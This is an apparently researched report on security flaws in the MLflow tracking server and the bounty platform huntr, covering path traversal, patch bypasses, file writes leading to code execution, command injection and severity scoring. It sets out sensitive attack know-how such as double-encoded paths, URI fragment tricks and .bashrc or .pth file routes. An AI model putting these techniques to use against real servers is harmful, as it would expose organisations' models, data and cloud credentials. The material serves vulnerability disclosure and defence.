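# MLflow vulnerabilities disclosed through huntr and Protect AI

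## The MLflow tracking server and how its flaws were reported

MLflow is open-source software for recording machine-learning experiments and storing the resulting models. Teams run it as a shared web server, called the tracking server. The machine it runs on tends to hold data worth stealing, including trained models, datasets and, often, the keys to the company's cloud storage. In March 2023, the security company Protect AI disclosed a serious flaw in MLflow. More followed, bringing the total to dozens. Many of these later flaws were reported through huntr, a bug bounty platform, which pays people for reporting software flaws. Many of the flaws let a stranger read files, write files or run code on the server.

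Databricks, a data and AI company, created MLflow and released it on 5 June 2018. In *Introducing MLflow*, Zaharia and Simeone (2018) explained that it was needed because people who train models usually want to try every available tool, whereas an ordinary software team picks one for each phase of its work. Two years later the project joined the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software independently of any single vendor. The Linux Foundation (2020) reported more than 2 million downloads a month, and Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023) reported 13 million by June 2023. Databricks also sells a hosted version, Managed MLflow.

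### Runs, artifacts and the source field

Work in MLflow starts with a run, which is one execution of training code. MLflow stores a run's settings and scores, which are small, in a database, and its files, called artifacts, in an artifact store. MLflow's *Architecture Overview* gives model weights, images and data files as typical artifacts, which are too large for the database. The artifact store can be a local folder or remote storage such as an Amazon S3 bucket. People use a web page or their own scripts to reach the tracking server, which provides access to both the database and the artifact store.

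By default, the server also handles artifact uploads and downloads. If the artifact store is a bucket, the server holds the cloud credentials, so users don't need their own. According to MLflow's guide to the tracking server, this means that anyone who can use the server in effect gets access to every artifact the server can reach. Administrators can turn off this proxying and have users connect to the bucket directly, each with their own credentials.

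MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows* uses a random forest as its example. A researcher trains the model, and her script logs it, which saves the model's files in that run's artifact folder. She then registers it in the model registry, the part of MLflow that lists named models and their numbered versions. The registry creates an entry under the name she chose, adds version 1, and records the version's source, which is the address of its files. Here the source is the path of the run's artifact folder. When a colleague later asks for version 1 by name, or by an alias such as "champion", MLflow looks up the version, finds where its files are, fetches them and loads the model.

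Several of the flaws begin with a model version's source, which normally points to a folder that MLflow itself filled. But Databricks' *Create Model Version*, a reference page for the request that creates a version, lists the source as a plain text field, so whoever sends the request decides what it contains. If the server later uses that text without checking it, the sender has chosen which files the server opens. MLflow now lets administrators set a pattern that every new source must match, such as one that allows only addresses inside MLflow's own artifact storage, but this check is off by default.

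In a path traversal attack, an attacker gets a program to open a file outside its permitted folder, typically by supplying a path that leads to a parent folder. Reading files this way leaks secrets. Writing them can be worse because a well-placed file can lead to remote code execution, in which the server runs commands that an attacker sends over the network. In a related attack, server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker makes the server send web requests to addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly. A common target is the cloud metadata service, an internal address from which a cloud machine fetches its temporary credentials. A patch bypass is a new way to exploit a flaw after maintainers have blocked an earlier one.

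MLflow does not require a login by default, though one would keep most strangers out. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, an administrator has to install extra components and turn on the login when starting the server. Even then, every user can read everything by default. Constantin's *Critical flaw in AI testing framework MLflow* reported that in March 2023 MLflow had no authentication mechanism, and that a team wanting a password had to put a separate proxy server in front of it.

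By default, current versions of the server accept connections only from the machine they run on, so a fresh installation on a laptop is not open to the internet. A shared server is of little use unless other machines can connect to it, but allowing those connections and requiring a login are separate settings, so an administrator can easily open the server without requiring a login.

### CVE numbers and severity scores

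A CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability, made up of a year and a serial number. Software companies, security firms, national response teams and bounty platforms can all become CVE assigners, and huntr was one. The assigner writes a short description, names the affected versions and usually adds a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above considered critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) often adds its own score.

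The two can disagree. CVE-2023-1177, the file-reading flaw that Protect AI reported in March 2023, has a 9.3 from huntr and a 9.8 from the NVD. The full record, in GCVE's *CVE-2023-1177* (2023), contains the ratings behind each number:

| | huntr | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality (exposure of data) | High | High |
| Integrity (unwanted changes to data) | Low | High |
| Availability (loss of service) | None | High |
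| Scope (harm reaches beyond the vulnerable program) | Changed | Unchanged |
| Exploitability subscore | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact subscore | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| CVSS score | 9.3 | 9.8 |

The NVD and huntr rated the attack equally easy, since it works over the network and needs no account or help from a user, but they disagreed about the damage. The version of CVSS used here adds the subscores for ease of attack and damage, then multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope is "changed". The NVD's score is therefore 3.9 + 5.9 = 9.8. Huntr marked the scope as changed, so its score is (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08, which rounds up to 9.3.

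huntr's ratings look like the better description of a flaw that reads files, since reading a file neither alters it nor takes the server down. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in the same record, also called the technical impact "partial". The NVD's ratings make more sense if one counts what an attacker could do next with a stolen key. Constantin's article gave a third figure, 10. A gap of half a point between two MLflow flaws therefore tells a reader very little unless the same body scored both.

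### From a private report to a bounty platform

Dan McInerney, a senior security engineer at Protect AI, found CVE-2023-1177 and reported it privately to the MLflow project. The maintainers fixed it in version 2.2.1, released on 2 March 2023, but Constantin noted that the release notes did not mention any security fix. huntr reserved the CVE number on 4 March and published the record on 24 March, so for about three weeks users had a patch but no public reason to install it quickly. Protect AI's announcement, *AIØD*, also covered a second flaw, CVE-2023-1176, and offered a tool that administrators could use to test their servers.

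Protect AI did not yet own huntr when its MLflow finding was reported there and huntr assigned it a CVE number. Adam Nygate had founded the platform in 2020 to cover open-source software in general, and by 2022 it was the fifth-largest assigner of CVEs in the world. Protect AI announced the purchase in August 2023 and narrowed the platform to AI and machine-learning software, citing the MLflow flaw as an example of the risks. The refocused platform had a network of more than ten thousand researchers. Its first contest offered a $50,000 reward and covered Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library of AI models.

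Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, as of April 2025, required a report to include a proof of concept showing that an attacker could exploit the flaw in realistic conditions, along with the reporter's exact software configuration. The configuration matters for MLflow because a flaw can depend on which options the administrator chose. Huntr usually checked reports itself and sometimes passed them to the software's maintainers for review.

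Protect AI then gathered the results into monthly vulnerability reports. It gave maintainers at least 45 days' notice before each publication but did not wait for a fix. Protect AI (2023), the November report, listed 15 flaws in several AI tools, six of which had no fix at publication. Protect AI (2024), the January report, listed eight flaws, the main ones in MLflow, and all eight had been fixed. For MLflow, the safe versions were 2.9.2 and later. The company said MLflow's maintainers worked constantly to address security issues promptly.

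The January report also stated, without giving a reason, that the MLflow flaws affected only the open-source project and not users of MLflow on Databricks. In GitHub advisory *GHSA-wp72-7hj9-5265*, the maintainers had explained that an earlier flaw, CVE-2023-1176, did not affect the hosted Databricks product or MLflow on Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning because neither uses the commands that start the open-source tracking server. The same explanation probably holds for the January 2024 list, but it does not cover every MLflow flaw, since some are in the code that loads a model on a user's own machine rather than in the server.

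### The end of the open-source programme

The security company Palo Alto Networks acquired both huntr and Protect AI, with the huntr acquisition coming in July 2025. Huntr later said in an FAQ that it would stop accepting reports on open-source software, the category that included MLflow, after 30 June 2026 and would freeze all existing ones on 31 July. Reports still unprocessed at the freeze would stay private and unpaid. Huntr kept a separate programme for flaws in model file formats, and otherwise turned to timed competitions in which researchers attack AI systems that the company controls.

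The company said a major reason for the change was to relieve maintainers, who had to sort through the incoming reports. Huntr's launch post, *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, said the change would relieve researchers too, and criticized the "heavy, slow burden of manual triage". Huntr advised maintainers to move to alternatives such as GitHub Security Advisories, a feature of the code-hosting site GitHub that lets outsiders report a flaw to a project privately.

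MLflow's maintainers had already stopped using huntr. By April 2026 MLflow's *Security Policy* ruled out reports through huntr and similar platforms and directed researchers to GitHub's private reporting instead. The maintainers blamed an excessive volume of low-quality, AI-generated reports, including duplicates and claims that nobody could reproduce, and said they would close any such report without review. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many other open-source projects, also stopped accepting huntr reports, and its *huntr.com discontinued* describes much the same experience. huntr itself mentioned the burden of triage but did not blame AI-generated reports for its closure.

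A snapshot of huntr's project page, *mlflow / mlflow*, from 22 May 2026 shows 31 reports dated 31 March to 30 April. Of these, 24 are labelled "duplicate" and three "not applicable". The researchers themselves had closed the other four, including one titled "Test Title". The bounty was $0 at every severity level.

The labels on these 31 reports do not mean the reports were worthless, because a duplicate may describe a real flaw that somebody else reported first. In April, for example, three researchers reported that the fix for CVE-2025-15379, a flaw made public on 30 March, was incomplete. All three reports ended up labelled "duplicate", as one would expect if several people examined the new patch at once. The page also shows only part of the list, with more behind a button, so it cannot be used to measure how many reports were valid.

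Huntr's *Participation Terms*, as of June 2026, transfer the rights in a report to Palo Alto Networks and bar the researcher from disclosing it to any third party. Read literally, the terms would prevent a researcher from taking a flaw to the maintainers, even if the report is valid and stuck in the frozen queue. It is unclear whether the company would enforce the ban in such a case.

Old reports may also become unavailable. huntr promised researchers and maintainers access to their past reports until 30 August 2026 and would not guarantee it after the end of October. It made no separate promise about the public report pages, which many CVE records cite as evidence. The record for CVE-2023-1177, for example, describes the flaw in a single line and links to a huntr page and a code change for the rest. If the huntr page disappears, readers will have to work out the details from the patch.

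### How many CVEs came through huntr

On 26 April 2026 the aggregator page *MLflow — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* counted 61 MLflow CVEs from all assigners and displayed the newest 30, which go back to June 2024. huntr's records name the product in a distinctive way, as "mlflow/mlflow", and that allows a rough sort:

| Apparent assigner | CVEs among the newest 30 |
|---|---|
| huntr | 17 |
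| HiddenLayer | 7 |
| Zero Day Initiative | 4 |
| CERT Polska | 2 |
| GitHub | 0 |

CVE-2023-1177 is among the 31 older entries, so huntr's total was at least 18 on that date. It was almost certainly higher, because many of the flaws in Protect AI's early reports date from before June 2024. A second aggregator, *mlflow Vulnerabilities*, listed 79 CVEs by 29 July 2026, though the two sites may count differently.

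The other CVE assigners ran their own channels. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, has seven CVEs dating from June 2024. One of them, described in OSV's *GHSA-wf7f-8fxf-xfxc* (2024), involves a malicious model that runs code on the user's computer. CERT Polska, the Polish national response team, published a flaw that let users download model files from experiments they did not have permission to access (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-94*, 2026).

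The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerability reports from researchers, as huntr did, but can take longer to publish them. It reported one flaw to MLflow's maintainers on 29 May 2025 and published it 127 days later, on 3 October, according to the timeline in its *MLflow Tracking Server Model Creation Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).

The count of zero for GitHub dates from April 2026, before huntr closed its programme. On 19 August, CERT-Renater, the response team of the French research network, issued a warning, *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN851* (2026), passing on three new MLflow advisories that had all appeared on GitHub.

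## Reading files on the server through the artifact endpoints

Protect AI announced CVE-2023-1177 in March 2023. Attackers could exploit the flaw with routine requests to three of the tracking server's endpoints, which are web server addresses that each handle one kind of request. The attacker first registered a model under any name, then created a version of it and set the version's source to the folder they wanted to read. MLflow expected the source to be the address of a run's artifact folder but accepted any folder on the machine. Finally, the attacker requested a file from that version by name. The server joined the name to the source, opened the file at that path and returned its contents.

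In Protect AI's example, the source is /etc, where Linux keeps its system settings, and the file is passwd. This file lists the machine's user accounts and their home folders, though despite its name it normally holds no passwords on a modern system. Constantin explained that it is a good first target because an attacker who knows the home folders knows where to look for keys.

An SSH key is a file that lets its holder log in to a machine without a password. Dan McInerney demonstrated the flaw on the folder holding his own SSH keys, according to a copy of his report in Vulners' *Local and Remote File Include in MLflow*. An attacker who stole a key could also log in to neighbouring servers that accept it. Amazon keys are usually stored in a standard place under the home folder too, and what they give access to depends on their permissions. The server could return only files that its account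 on the machine could read, so the damage depended partly on how carefully an administrator had set up that account.

The source could also be the address of an S3 bucket. The server would then use its own credentials to fetch the files and pass them on, so an attacker could take a company's models without having those credentials. According to Constantin, Protect AI found that seven in ten of the publicly reachable MLflow servers used S3.

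### The fix in version 2.2.1

The maintainers fixed the flaw within days of McInerney's private report, and he later filed it on huntr solely to get a CVE number. *MLflow 2.2.1 released!* (Zumar, 2023), which announced the repaired version, lists only one change, to a search that returned too many results by default. The notes for the previous version, 2.2.0, include a ban on creating model versions with local folders as their source, listed among the ordinary bug fixes. That ban looks like part of the same repair.

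Protect AI disclosed a milder flaw, CVE-2023-1176, at the same time. In the request that looks up a model by name, a caller could supply a file path instead and learn whether the file existed, but not what it contained. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2023-1176* (2023), gives the flaw a severity of 3.3 and lists 2.2.1 as the fixed version. MITRE's CVE record, *Absolute Path Traversal in mlflow/mlflow* (2023), lists 2.2.2. The later version is probably right, because MLflow's notes for 2.2.2 describe a change that stops this lookup from accepting a file path as a model's name.

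Version 2.2.2 also relaxed the ban on local sources. A caller could now use a local folder if it was inside the artifact folder of a run that the caller named. This rule was sensible, but the server applied it only to sources that a small function, `is_local_uri`, classified as local. Several of the later bypasses work by making this function misclassify a source.

### The bypasses of March and April 2023

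On 27 March, three days after the record for CVE-2023-1177 became public, the huntr user iamnoooob reported a way around the fix. Protect AI explained it as a path beginning "/./", which got past a test for paths beginning with a slash. The researcher's more exact report, which Vulners also copied, attributes the bypass to the function is_local_uri, which classed any file URI with a hostname as remote. The hostname comes just before the path and is normally left empty to mean the local machine. The researcher put a single dot there, so MLflow skipped its rule for local folders but still read the file from its own disk.

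MLflow developer harupy fixed this in *Disallow using a file URI as model version source*, which added the dot and names beginning with "localhost" to the values that count as local. A reviewer asked for 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses for itself, and harupy agreed to include it. These additions covered only three known tricks, but the change also refused all file addresses as sources unless an administrator switched on a setting that the reviewer wanted documented as risky. MLflow shipped the fix in version 2.3.0. GitLab's *CVE-2023-2780* (2023) links that CVE number to this bypass.

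CVE-2023-2356, which the GitHub user pakesson-truesec had reported privately, followed on 20 April. MLflow had rules for local sources but did not check the path of a remote one. *BF Specification of CVE-2023-2356*, from the US standards agency NIST, therefore classes the error as missing code rather than faulty code. An attacker could start with an address that named another machine, so that MLflow classed it as remote, and then add enough references to parent folders to reach the top of the disk.

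Sources disagree about which machine's files the bypass exposed. Protect AI inferred from the patch that it exposed only the remote artifact store. But the vulnerability report, Vulners' *LFI in Model Version REST API creation* (2023), describes reading the tracking server's password file, and a comment in the patch says the tracking server's file system is what needs protecting. The report is better evidence than Protect AI's inference because it describes the attack directly.

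Wilson (2023) committed a fix, *Disable ability to provide relative paths in sources*, on the day of the report. The new code extracts the path from the address and resolves any references to parent folders. If the result differs from the text the caller supplied, the server rejects the source. Wilson's tests cover web addresses, file-transfer addresses, S3 buckets and MLflow's own artifact addresses.

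Protect AI's post of June 2023 gives 2.2.3 as the version that fixed both bypasses, but MLflow never released a 2.2.3. The list of affected versions in GCVE's *PYSEC-2023-68* (2023) skips from 2.2.2 to 2.3.0, as do MLflow's release notes. At the end of the post, Protect AI instead recommends 2.3.0, which fixed CVE-2023-2780 but left users exposed to CVE-2023-2356. MLflow shipped Wilson's patch for that flaw in 2.3.1, the version named in the GitHub advisory, and this time used the release notes to call the flaw critical and urge people to upgrade.

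### One path check behind seven endpoints

The server builds the path it opens from the source and the name of the file that the caller requests. MLflow checked the file name with a separate function, validate_path_is_safe, written in February 2023 as part of the work on CVE-2023-1177. Vulners' *Multiple path traversals on Windows hosts* (2023), a copy of a huntr report from 28 April, lists the function's three tests. The function rejected a path if it contained any separator other than a forward slash, if it contained a reference to a parent folder, or if it was absolute under the rules of Linux and similar systems, meaning that it began with a slash.

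An absolute Windows path begins with a drive letter, not a slash. If it is written with forward slashes, it also contains no forbidden separator or reference to a parent folder, so it passed all three tests. When a program joins a trusted folder to an absolute path, the absolute path normally replaces the folder, so the caller can reach the whole drive.

Seven endpoints relied on this function. Two list the files in a folder, three download a file, one uploads a file and one deletes a file, so the flaw could also have let an attacker write and delete files. The researcher claimed that an attacker would have full control of the file system, but the deletion and one of the downloads failed in his own tests. Tenable's *CVE-2023-3765* (2023), an entry in the security company's database, gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.

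MLflow's maintainers fixed the check in version 2.5.0 and told Windows users to upgrade as soon as possible. Nearly twelve weeks passed between the report and the public CVE record of 19 July, longer than for the other vulnerabilities. Because the seven endpoints shared one function, the maintainers could repair them all in one place. Less than a year later, in January 2024, Protect AI described another bypass of the file path check, again limited to certain operating systems, that exposed the contents of sensitive files.

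### Queries, fragments and encoded characters

Snyk's *Arbitrary File Read Affecting mlflow package* (2023) describes a flaw, disclosed on 20 December 2023, that again exploited is_local_uri, a function used in the source check, to bypass the fix for CVE-2023-2780. In April 2024, GitLab's *CVE-2024-3573* (2024) recorded another case, in which the function misclassified URIs whose scheme was "file" or empty.

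Other researchers hid the traversal elsewhere in the address instead of targeting the classification. Besides its path, a web address can have a query, which follows a question mark, and a fragment, which follows a hash sign. Wilson's April 2023 patch resolved only the path. CVE-2023-6909, fixed in version 2.9.2, is one of these later flaws. By that version, MLflow also blocked references to parent folders in the query.

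MLflow was not yet blocking path traversal sequences in the URI fragment. Tenable's *CVE-2024-1483* describes an attack on version 2.9.2 that replaced the earlier attack's question mark with a hash sign. CVE-2024-2928 results from the same omission. Protect AI's *LFI Vulnerability via URI Fragment* (2024) explains that the patches checked the query string but not the fragment, so a caller could again reach the password file. MLflow fixed this in version 2.11.3. CVE-2024-3848 also used the fragment, and its record calls it a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-6909.

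Text after a hash sign in an address could affect which file the server opened, because MLflow converted the address into a path on disk and included text from outside the part it had checked. In ordinary web addresses this text, called the fragment, has no such effect because browsers don't send it to the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1638* (2026) describes the same mistake in version 2.15.1, in the code for DBFS, the Databricks file system. MLflow checked the path of the address, then joined the whole address, including the query, to a local file address.

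CVE-2024-1558 involved encoded characters in web addresses, which are written as a percent sign and a number and must be decoded before a program can interpret the address. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-1558*, the flaw came from how MLflow handled decoded characters in its check and then used the original source to create the model version. The text that the server used therefore differed slightly from the text that had passed the check.

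### Checking the text or checking the destination

The maintainers usually responded to these reports quickly, and Protect AI praised them for promptly fixing the original flaw and both spring bypasses. But quick patches tend to block only the example in the report, and most of these did so by adding to a list of forbidden text.

A check of this kind examines how a path is written, and the path to a single file can be written in many ways. The check has to catch every string that later code will turn into a forbidden path, on every operating system, in every part of a URL, and both before and after decoding, because an attacker needs only one that it misses. Because MLflow is open source, each patch also shows outsiders which forms the maintainers have considered.

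The usual alternative is to work out the final path and test whether it lies inside the allowed folder. Suppose a run keeps its artifacts in /data/runs/42/artifacts and a caller asks for plots/../model.pkl, where the two dots mean "go up one folder". The final path is /data/runs/42/artifacts/model.pkl, which is inside the folder, so the server can safely return the file, although a check for dots would have refused the request. The test rejects any path that leads outside the folder, whether through dots, a drive letter or a fragment, so developers don't have to anticipate each trick.

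Wilson's patch resolved the path and compared the result with the caller's text, which showed only that the text was already a resolved path, not that it led to a permitted location. The rule in 2.2.2 for local folders did check the location, but the attackers avoided it by having their sources classed as remote. A location check has to cover every route to the disk and use the same final path that the server will open, or it fails as it did in CVE-2024-1558.

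It also does little for a bucket, which has no folder on the server's disk to compare with. A list of permitted addresses works better there. Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-1176* (2023) recommends accepting only input known to be good as a general principle. MLflow's optional pattern for sources works this way if an administrator makes the pattern narrow. NewReleases' *pypi mlflow 2.22.3* shows that the maintainers also added this option to the older 2.x series, for teams that had not moved to version 3.

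Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69148* (2026) describes a flaw, published on 17 August 2026, that affects MLflow servers where users log in. A user could create a model version whose source was the artifact folder of someone else's run. MLflow checked that the source was inside that run's folder, but not that the user had permission to read the run. Version 3.15.0 added the permission check.

### CVE-2026-2614 and the return of the 2023 route

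MLflow's model registry now also stores prompts, which are text templates for language models, and marks them with a tag on the model version. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026) explains that in MLflow 3.9.0 and earlier, a request to create a model version skipped the source check if it carried this tag. The advisory gives no reason for the exception, but presumably the source did not seem to matter because a prompt has no model files.

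But the endpoint that serves a version's files did not check whether the version was a prompt. An outside attacker could add the tag, set the source to a system folder and request a file from it. The attack resembled McInerney's from three years earlier and needed no dots, fragments or encoded characters. The flaw scored 7.5, and MLflow fixed it in 3.10.0.

The server never ran the source check, so improving that check would not have prevented this. A second check when the server reads the file probably would have, because the password file is outside every artifact folder, whatever tag the caller put on the version.

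## Writing and deleting files, and running code

An attacker who can read a tracking server's files still has to find a useful secret among them and somewhere to use it. Writing a file can be a more direct way in, because computers run some files automatically.

### How a written file becomes running code

An attacker who can overwrite files on a Linux machine can run code by adding commands to .bashrc, a script usually found in a user's home folder that runs when the user opens a session. OSV's *Remote Code Execution due to Full Controled File Write in mlflow* (2026) describes this route for CVE-2023-6018, the best documented of MLflow's file-write flaws. The attacker has to wait for the next login unless the machine accepts SSH connections. In that case, as Protect AI pointed out in November 2023, attackers can add their own SSH key to the server and log in themselves.

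*MLflow CVE-2023-6018*, by the network security company SonicWall, describes a third route. MLflow is written mostly in Python, which looks in its package folder for .pth files when it starts and can run code in them. An attacker who puts such a file there only has to wait for the server to restart.

All three routes depend on permissions, since the server can write only where its account can. The system's password file normally belongs to root, the administrator account, so an attacker can overwrite it only if MLflow runs as root. But an ordinary account can usually write to its own home folder, which holds both the login script and the list of accepted SSH keys. Running MLflow under an ordinary account therefore limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, and the attacker's code can still use any cloud credentials the server holds. Using a dedicated account that nobody logs in to, with SSH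 access switched off, closes the first two routes, but the Python route stays open if that account owns the package folder.

### CVE-2023-6018: a file listing from the attacker's server

In SonicWall's account of CVE-2023-6018, the attacker registers a model with two versions. The source of version 1 is on a web server that the attacker controls, which responds to requests like an MLflow artifact store. The source of version 2 is a reference to version 1. The attacker then requests a file from version 2 through the tracking server.

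The tracking server looks up version 2, follows the reference to version 1, and requests a list of files from the attacker's machine. The attacker's machine returns the path of a file on the tracking server, such as a login script, instead of a path inside the model's folder. MLflow joins this path to its download folder without checking it. As in the file-reading flaws, an absolute path or a reference to a parent folder leads outside the download folder, and MLflow writes the attacker's file to that location.

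The harmful path arrives later, in a reply from another machine, so the attacker's own requests don't have to contain a forbidden path. Checking the source and the requested file name for path traversal would therefore not have stopped the attack. MLflow could have caught the path by checking the final destination just before writing the file.

Huntr published the flaw on 16 November 2023 and listed every version up to "latest" as affected, so no fixed release existed that day. OSV lists 2.9.1 as the last affected version and 2.9.2 as the first safe one. *CVE-2023-6018* (2023), from Safety, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, lists 2.9.0 as the first safe version but links to the same code change, so the two records differ only on which release first contained it. Version 2.9.2 is safe by either account. The record of another flaw, published on 15 December, already lists 2.9.2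 as the fixed version, so users probably waited about a month at most.

GCVE's *MLflow Arbitrary File Write* (2023), a November 2026 copy of the official record, still lists "latest" as affected. An administrator who relied on it alone would wrongly conclude that no safe version exists.

### Other ways to write to the server

On the same day, huntr published CVE-2023-6015, which let an attacker upload files to the server. According to Safety, it affected only Windows users. GitLab's *CVE-2023-6015* (2023) lists 2.8.1 as the fixed version. SecurityWeek's *Over a Dozen Exploitable Vulnerabilities Found in AI/ML Tools* reported a score of 10 for both CVE-2023-6015 and CVE-2023-6018.

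The NVD gave CVE-2023-6015 a score of only 7.5. OSV (2023) reproduces the NVD's ratings, which are high for exposure of data and none for unwanted changes. These two ratings should be reversed, because the flaw lets an attacker put files on a server, but the score would still be 7.5. If the NVD had also taken into account that the attacker could then run code, the score would have been 9.8, the same as for CVE-2023-6018.

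Huntr published two more vulnerabilities on 20 December 2023, with very short descriptions. CVE-2023-6975 let an attacker run commands on the machine. OSV's *CVE-2023-6975* (2023) lists 2.9.2 as the fixed version, and its ratings work out to a score of 9.8. According to OpenCVE (2023), CVE-2023-6976 let an attacker write any file anywhere the server had permission to write. It scores lower, at 8.8, because the attacker needs an account with basic rights, according to the ratings listed by the security company Intruder. That requirement presumably offers no protection on a server without a login. The NVD lists versions before 2.9.2 as affected.

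Version 2.9.2 also fixed CVE-2023-6709, which did not involve writing a file. *MLflow and ClearML Platform Security Update Advisories*, from the South Korean security company AhnLab, attributes the flaw to Jinja2, a Python library that fills in text templates. Templates can contain code, so a program that treats an outsider's text as a template may run the outsider's code.

Researchers kept reporting similar flaws after 2023, through huntr and elsewhere. In October 2025 the Zero Day Initiative published CVE-2025-11201, in which MLflow failed to check a path supplied by the caller when it handled model files. The Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published in February 2026, describes the same mistake in the handling of artifact paths. vuln.today's *Mlflow* lists that flaw as CVE-2026-2033, with a score of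 8.1. Neither attack requires a login, and both let the attacker run code under the server's account.

Muhammad Fadilullah Dzaki found the second flaw, and the Zero Day Initiative reported it to the maintainers on 31 July 2025, 197 days before publishing it. Both notices link to a fix but leave out the steps of the attack, so it is unclear from them whether the flaws bypassed earlier patches or were old mistakes nobody had noticed.

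### Deleting files, and double decoding

CVE-2023-6831 was a path traversal flaw in MLflow's artifact deletion code. It let an attacker with basic privileges delete files outside the artifact folder. GCVE's *Path Traversal* (2023) gives it a severity score of 8.1, with high impact on integrity and availability and none on confidentiality. MLflow fixed the flaw in version 2.9.2.

That fix was incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2024-1560 Detail* (2024) describes a bypass that deletes whole folders and still worked in 2.9.2, because MLflow decoded the path twice. In encoded form, a dot is %2e and a percent sign is %25. An attacker can therefore encode a dot, then encode the percent sign of the result:

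| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The attacker sends | %252e |
| MLflow decodes once and checks the path | %2e |
| MLflow decodes again and deletes | . |

MLflow checks paths for two dots in a row, which refer to a parent folder, but it runs this check after decoding the path only once. If the dots were encoded twice, the check doesn't find them and the path passes. A second decoding then produces the dots, and MLflow deletes a folder that the check would have protected. The NVD attributes this to an unnecessary decoding step in the function that deletes artifacts from a local folder. Removing that step, or checking the path after the last decoding, would fix it.

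The NVD published the bypass in April 2024. Its entry lists no fixed version, though "up to version 2.9.2" suggests that a later release fixed it. Protect AI had recommended 2.9.2 or later in January, so administrators who installed 2.9.2 on that advice were still exposed.

### Hostile datasets, models and archives

An attacker can trigger the flaws above, except perhaps the template flaw, by sending requests to a server, but CVE-2024-0520 requires someone else to load a dataset that the attacker controls. When MLflow downloads a dataset from a web address, it takes the file's name from the web server's reply or from the address itself. GCVE's *Remote Code Execution due to Full Controlled File Write in mlflow/mlflow* (2024) explains that before version 2.9.0, MLflow used that name to build the path on disk without checking it, so a malicious web server could control where the file was written.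 The flaw closely resembles CVE-2023-6018, because in both cases MLflow used an unchecked path from a machine it had just contacted.

Protect AI wrote that users could be tricked into using such a dataset and that this could lead to code running on the MLflow server. However, the flaw is in MLflow's dataset-loading code, so the file should be written to whichever machine loads the dataset, which is often a laptop or a training machine rather than the tracking server.

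A malicious model can be dangerous even without path traversal. HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024) covers two flaws, CVE-2024-37052 and CVE-2024-37053, in how MLflow loads models made with scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. MLflow can store these models as pickle files, a Python format that can include instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file. An attacker who tampers with the file can run code on the machine of anyone who loads it.

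Unpacking archives carries a similar risk. A tar.gz archive packs many files into one and records a path for each. If a program doesn't check those paths when unpacking, an attacker can use path traversal to place a file elsewhere on the machine. huntr issued two CVE numbers for this mistake in an MLflow function that unpacks models. GitLab's *CVE-2025-15031* (2026) and GCVE's *Path Traversal Vulnerability in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), which covers CVE-2025-15036, cite the same source file and the same code change, so they almost certainly describe one flaw that was reported twice. GitLab lists the fix in a preliminary release of 3.9.0, and GCVE lists it in 3.9.0 itself.

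Huntr's scores for the two records differ by more than a point, though both appear to describe the same mistake. It gave CVE-2025-15031 an 8.1, assuming that the attacker is on a neighbouring network and needs no help from a user, according to the CVE Program's *Path Traversal Vulnerability in mlflow/mlflow* (2026). Twelve days later it published CVE-2025-15036 with a 9.6, assuming that the attacker can be anywhere but needs a user to do something. The second assumption fits better, since somebody has to unpack the archive.

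### Commands built from text

In a command injection, a program inserts outside text into a command and passes the result to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The shell treats some punctuation marks as the end of one command and the start of the next, so text containing such a mark can add another command.

CVE-2025-14287 was a flaw in MLflow's tools for SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and hosting models. A user launching a model from the command line could name a container image (a ready-made package of software), and MLflow put that name into a shell command without checking it. MLflow 3.7.0 fixed the flaw, according to GCVE's *Command Injection in mlflow/mlflow* (2026).

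The flaw matters when the name comes from somebody other than the person running the command, for example when an automated build system reads it from a file that outsiders can edit. A person who types the name themselves can already run commands on that machine, so they gain nothing from the flaw. Huntr scored it 7.5 and the NVD 8.8, both treating it as a network attack that needs a user's help. Red Hat, which includes MLflow in one of its products, scored it 7.8 as an attack by somebody already on the machine, which seems closest to how the tool works.

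CVE-2025-15379 is more serious because the malicious command is contained in a model. An MLflow model includes a list of the Python packages it needs. When a user deployed a model with an option that installs those packages directly into the existing Python environment, MLflow copied the list into a shell command. An attacker could add a command to the list, and it would run when somebody deployed the model with that option. The CVE Program's *Command Injection in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) lists 3.8.2 as the fixed version, while OSV's *MLflow Command Injection vulnerability* (2026) lists 3.8.1. Red Hat advised users to avoid the option or to deploy only models from sources they trust.

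That advice is still sensible after the fix, because a model's package list can include a malicious package, and installing it can run code without any command injection.

In April 2026, several researchers reported that MLflow had fixed only one of several similar routes. The report titles on Huntr's project page suggest they meant two other ways of preparing a model's Python environment, with the tools virtualenv and conda. Four accounts reported an injection through conda, and one reported the virtualenv route. Huntr labelled these five reports "duplicate", but not an earlier copy of the virtualenv report, which its author had withdrawn.

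The labels do not show what MLflow's maintainers thought, since the page does not identify the original report or its outcome. The maintainers had also ruled out huntr reports by then, so they may never have judged these. Four people naming the same weak spot is some, but not strong, evidence that it was real, because they could have given the same patch to the same AI tools and received the same wrong answer.

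### Severity scores and the need for a victim

A stranger can scan the internet for vulnerable servers and attack each one without waiting for anybody. A hostile model or dataset works only if someone uses it, so the attacker has to find a victim and win their trust. The CVSS scores barely reflect this difference:

| Flaw | What has to happen | huntr score | NVD score | EPSS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
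| CVE-2023-6018 | Attacker reaches the server | 10.0 | 9.8 | 48% |
| CVE-2023-6976 | Attacker reaches the server | 8.8 | 8.8 | 1.0% |
| CVE-2023-6831 | Attacker reaches the server | 8.1 | 8.1 | 74% |
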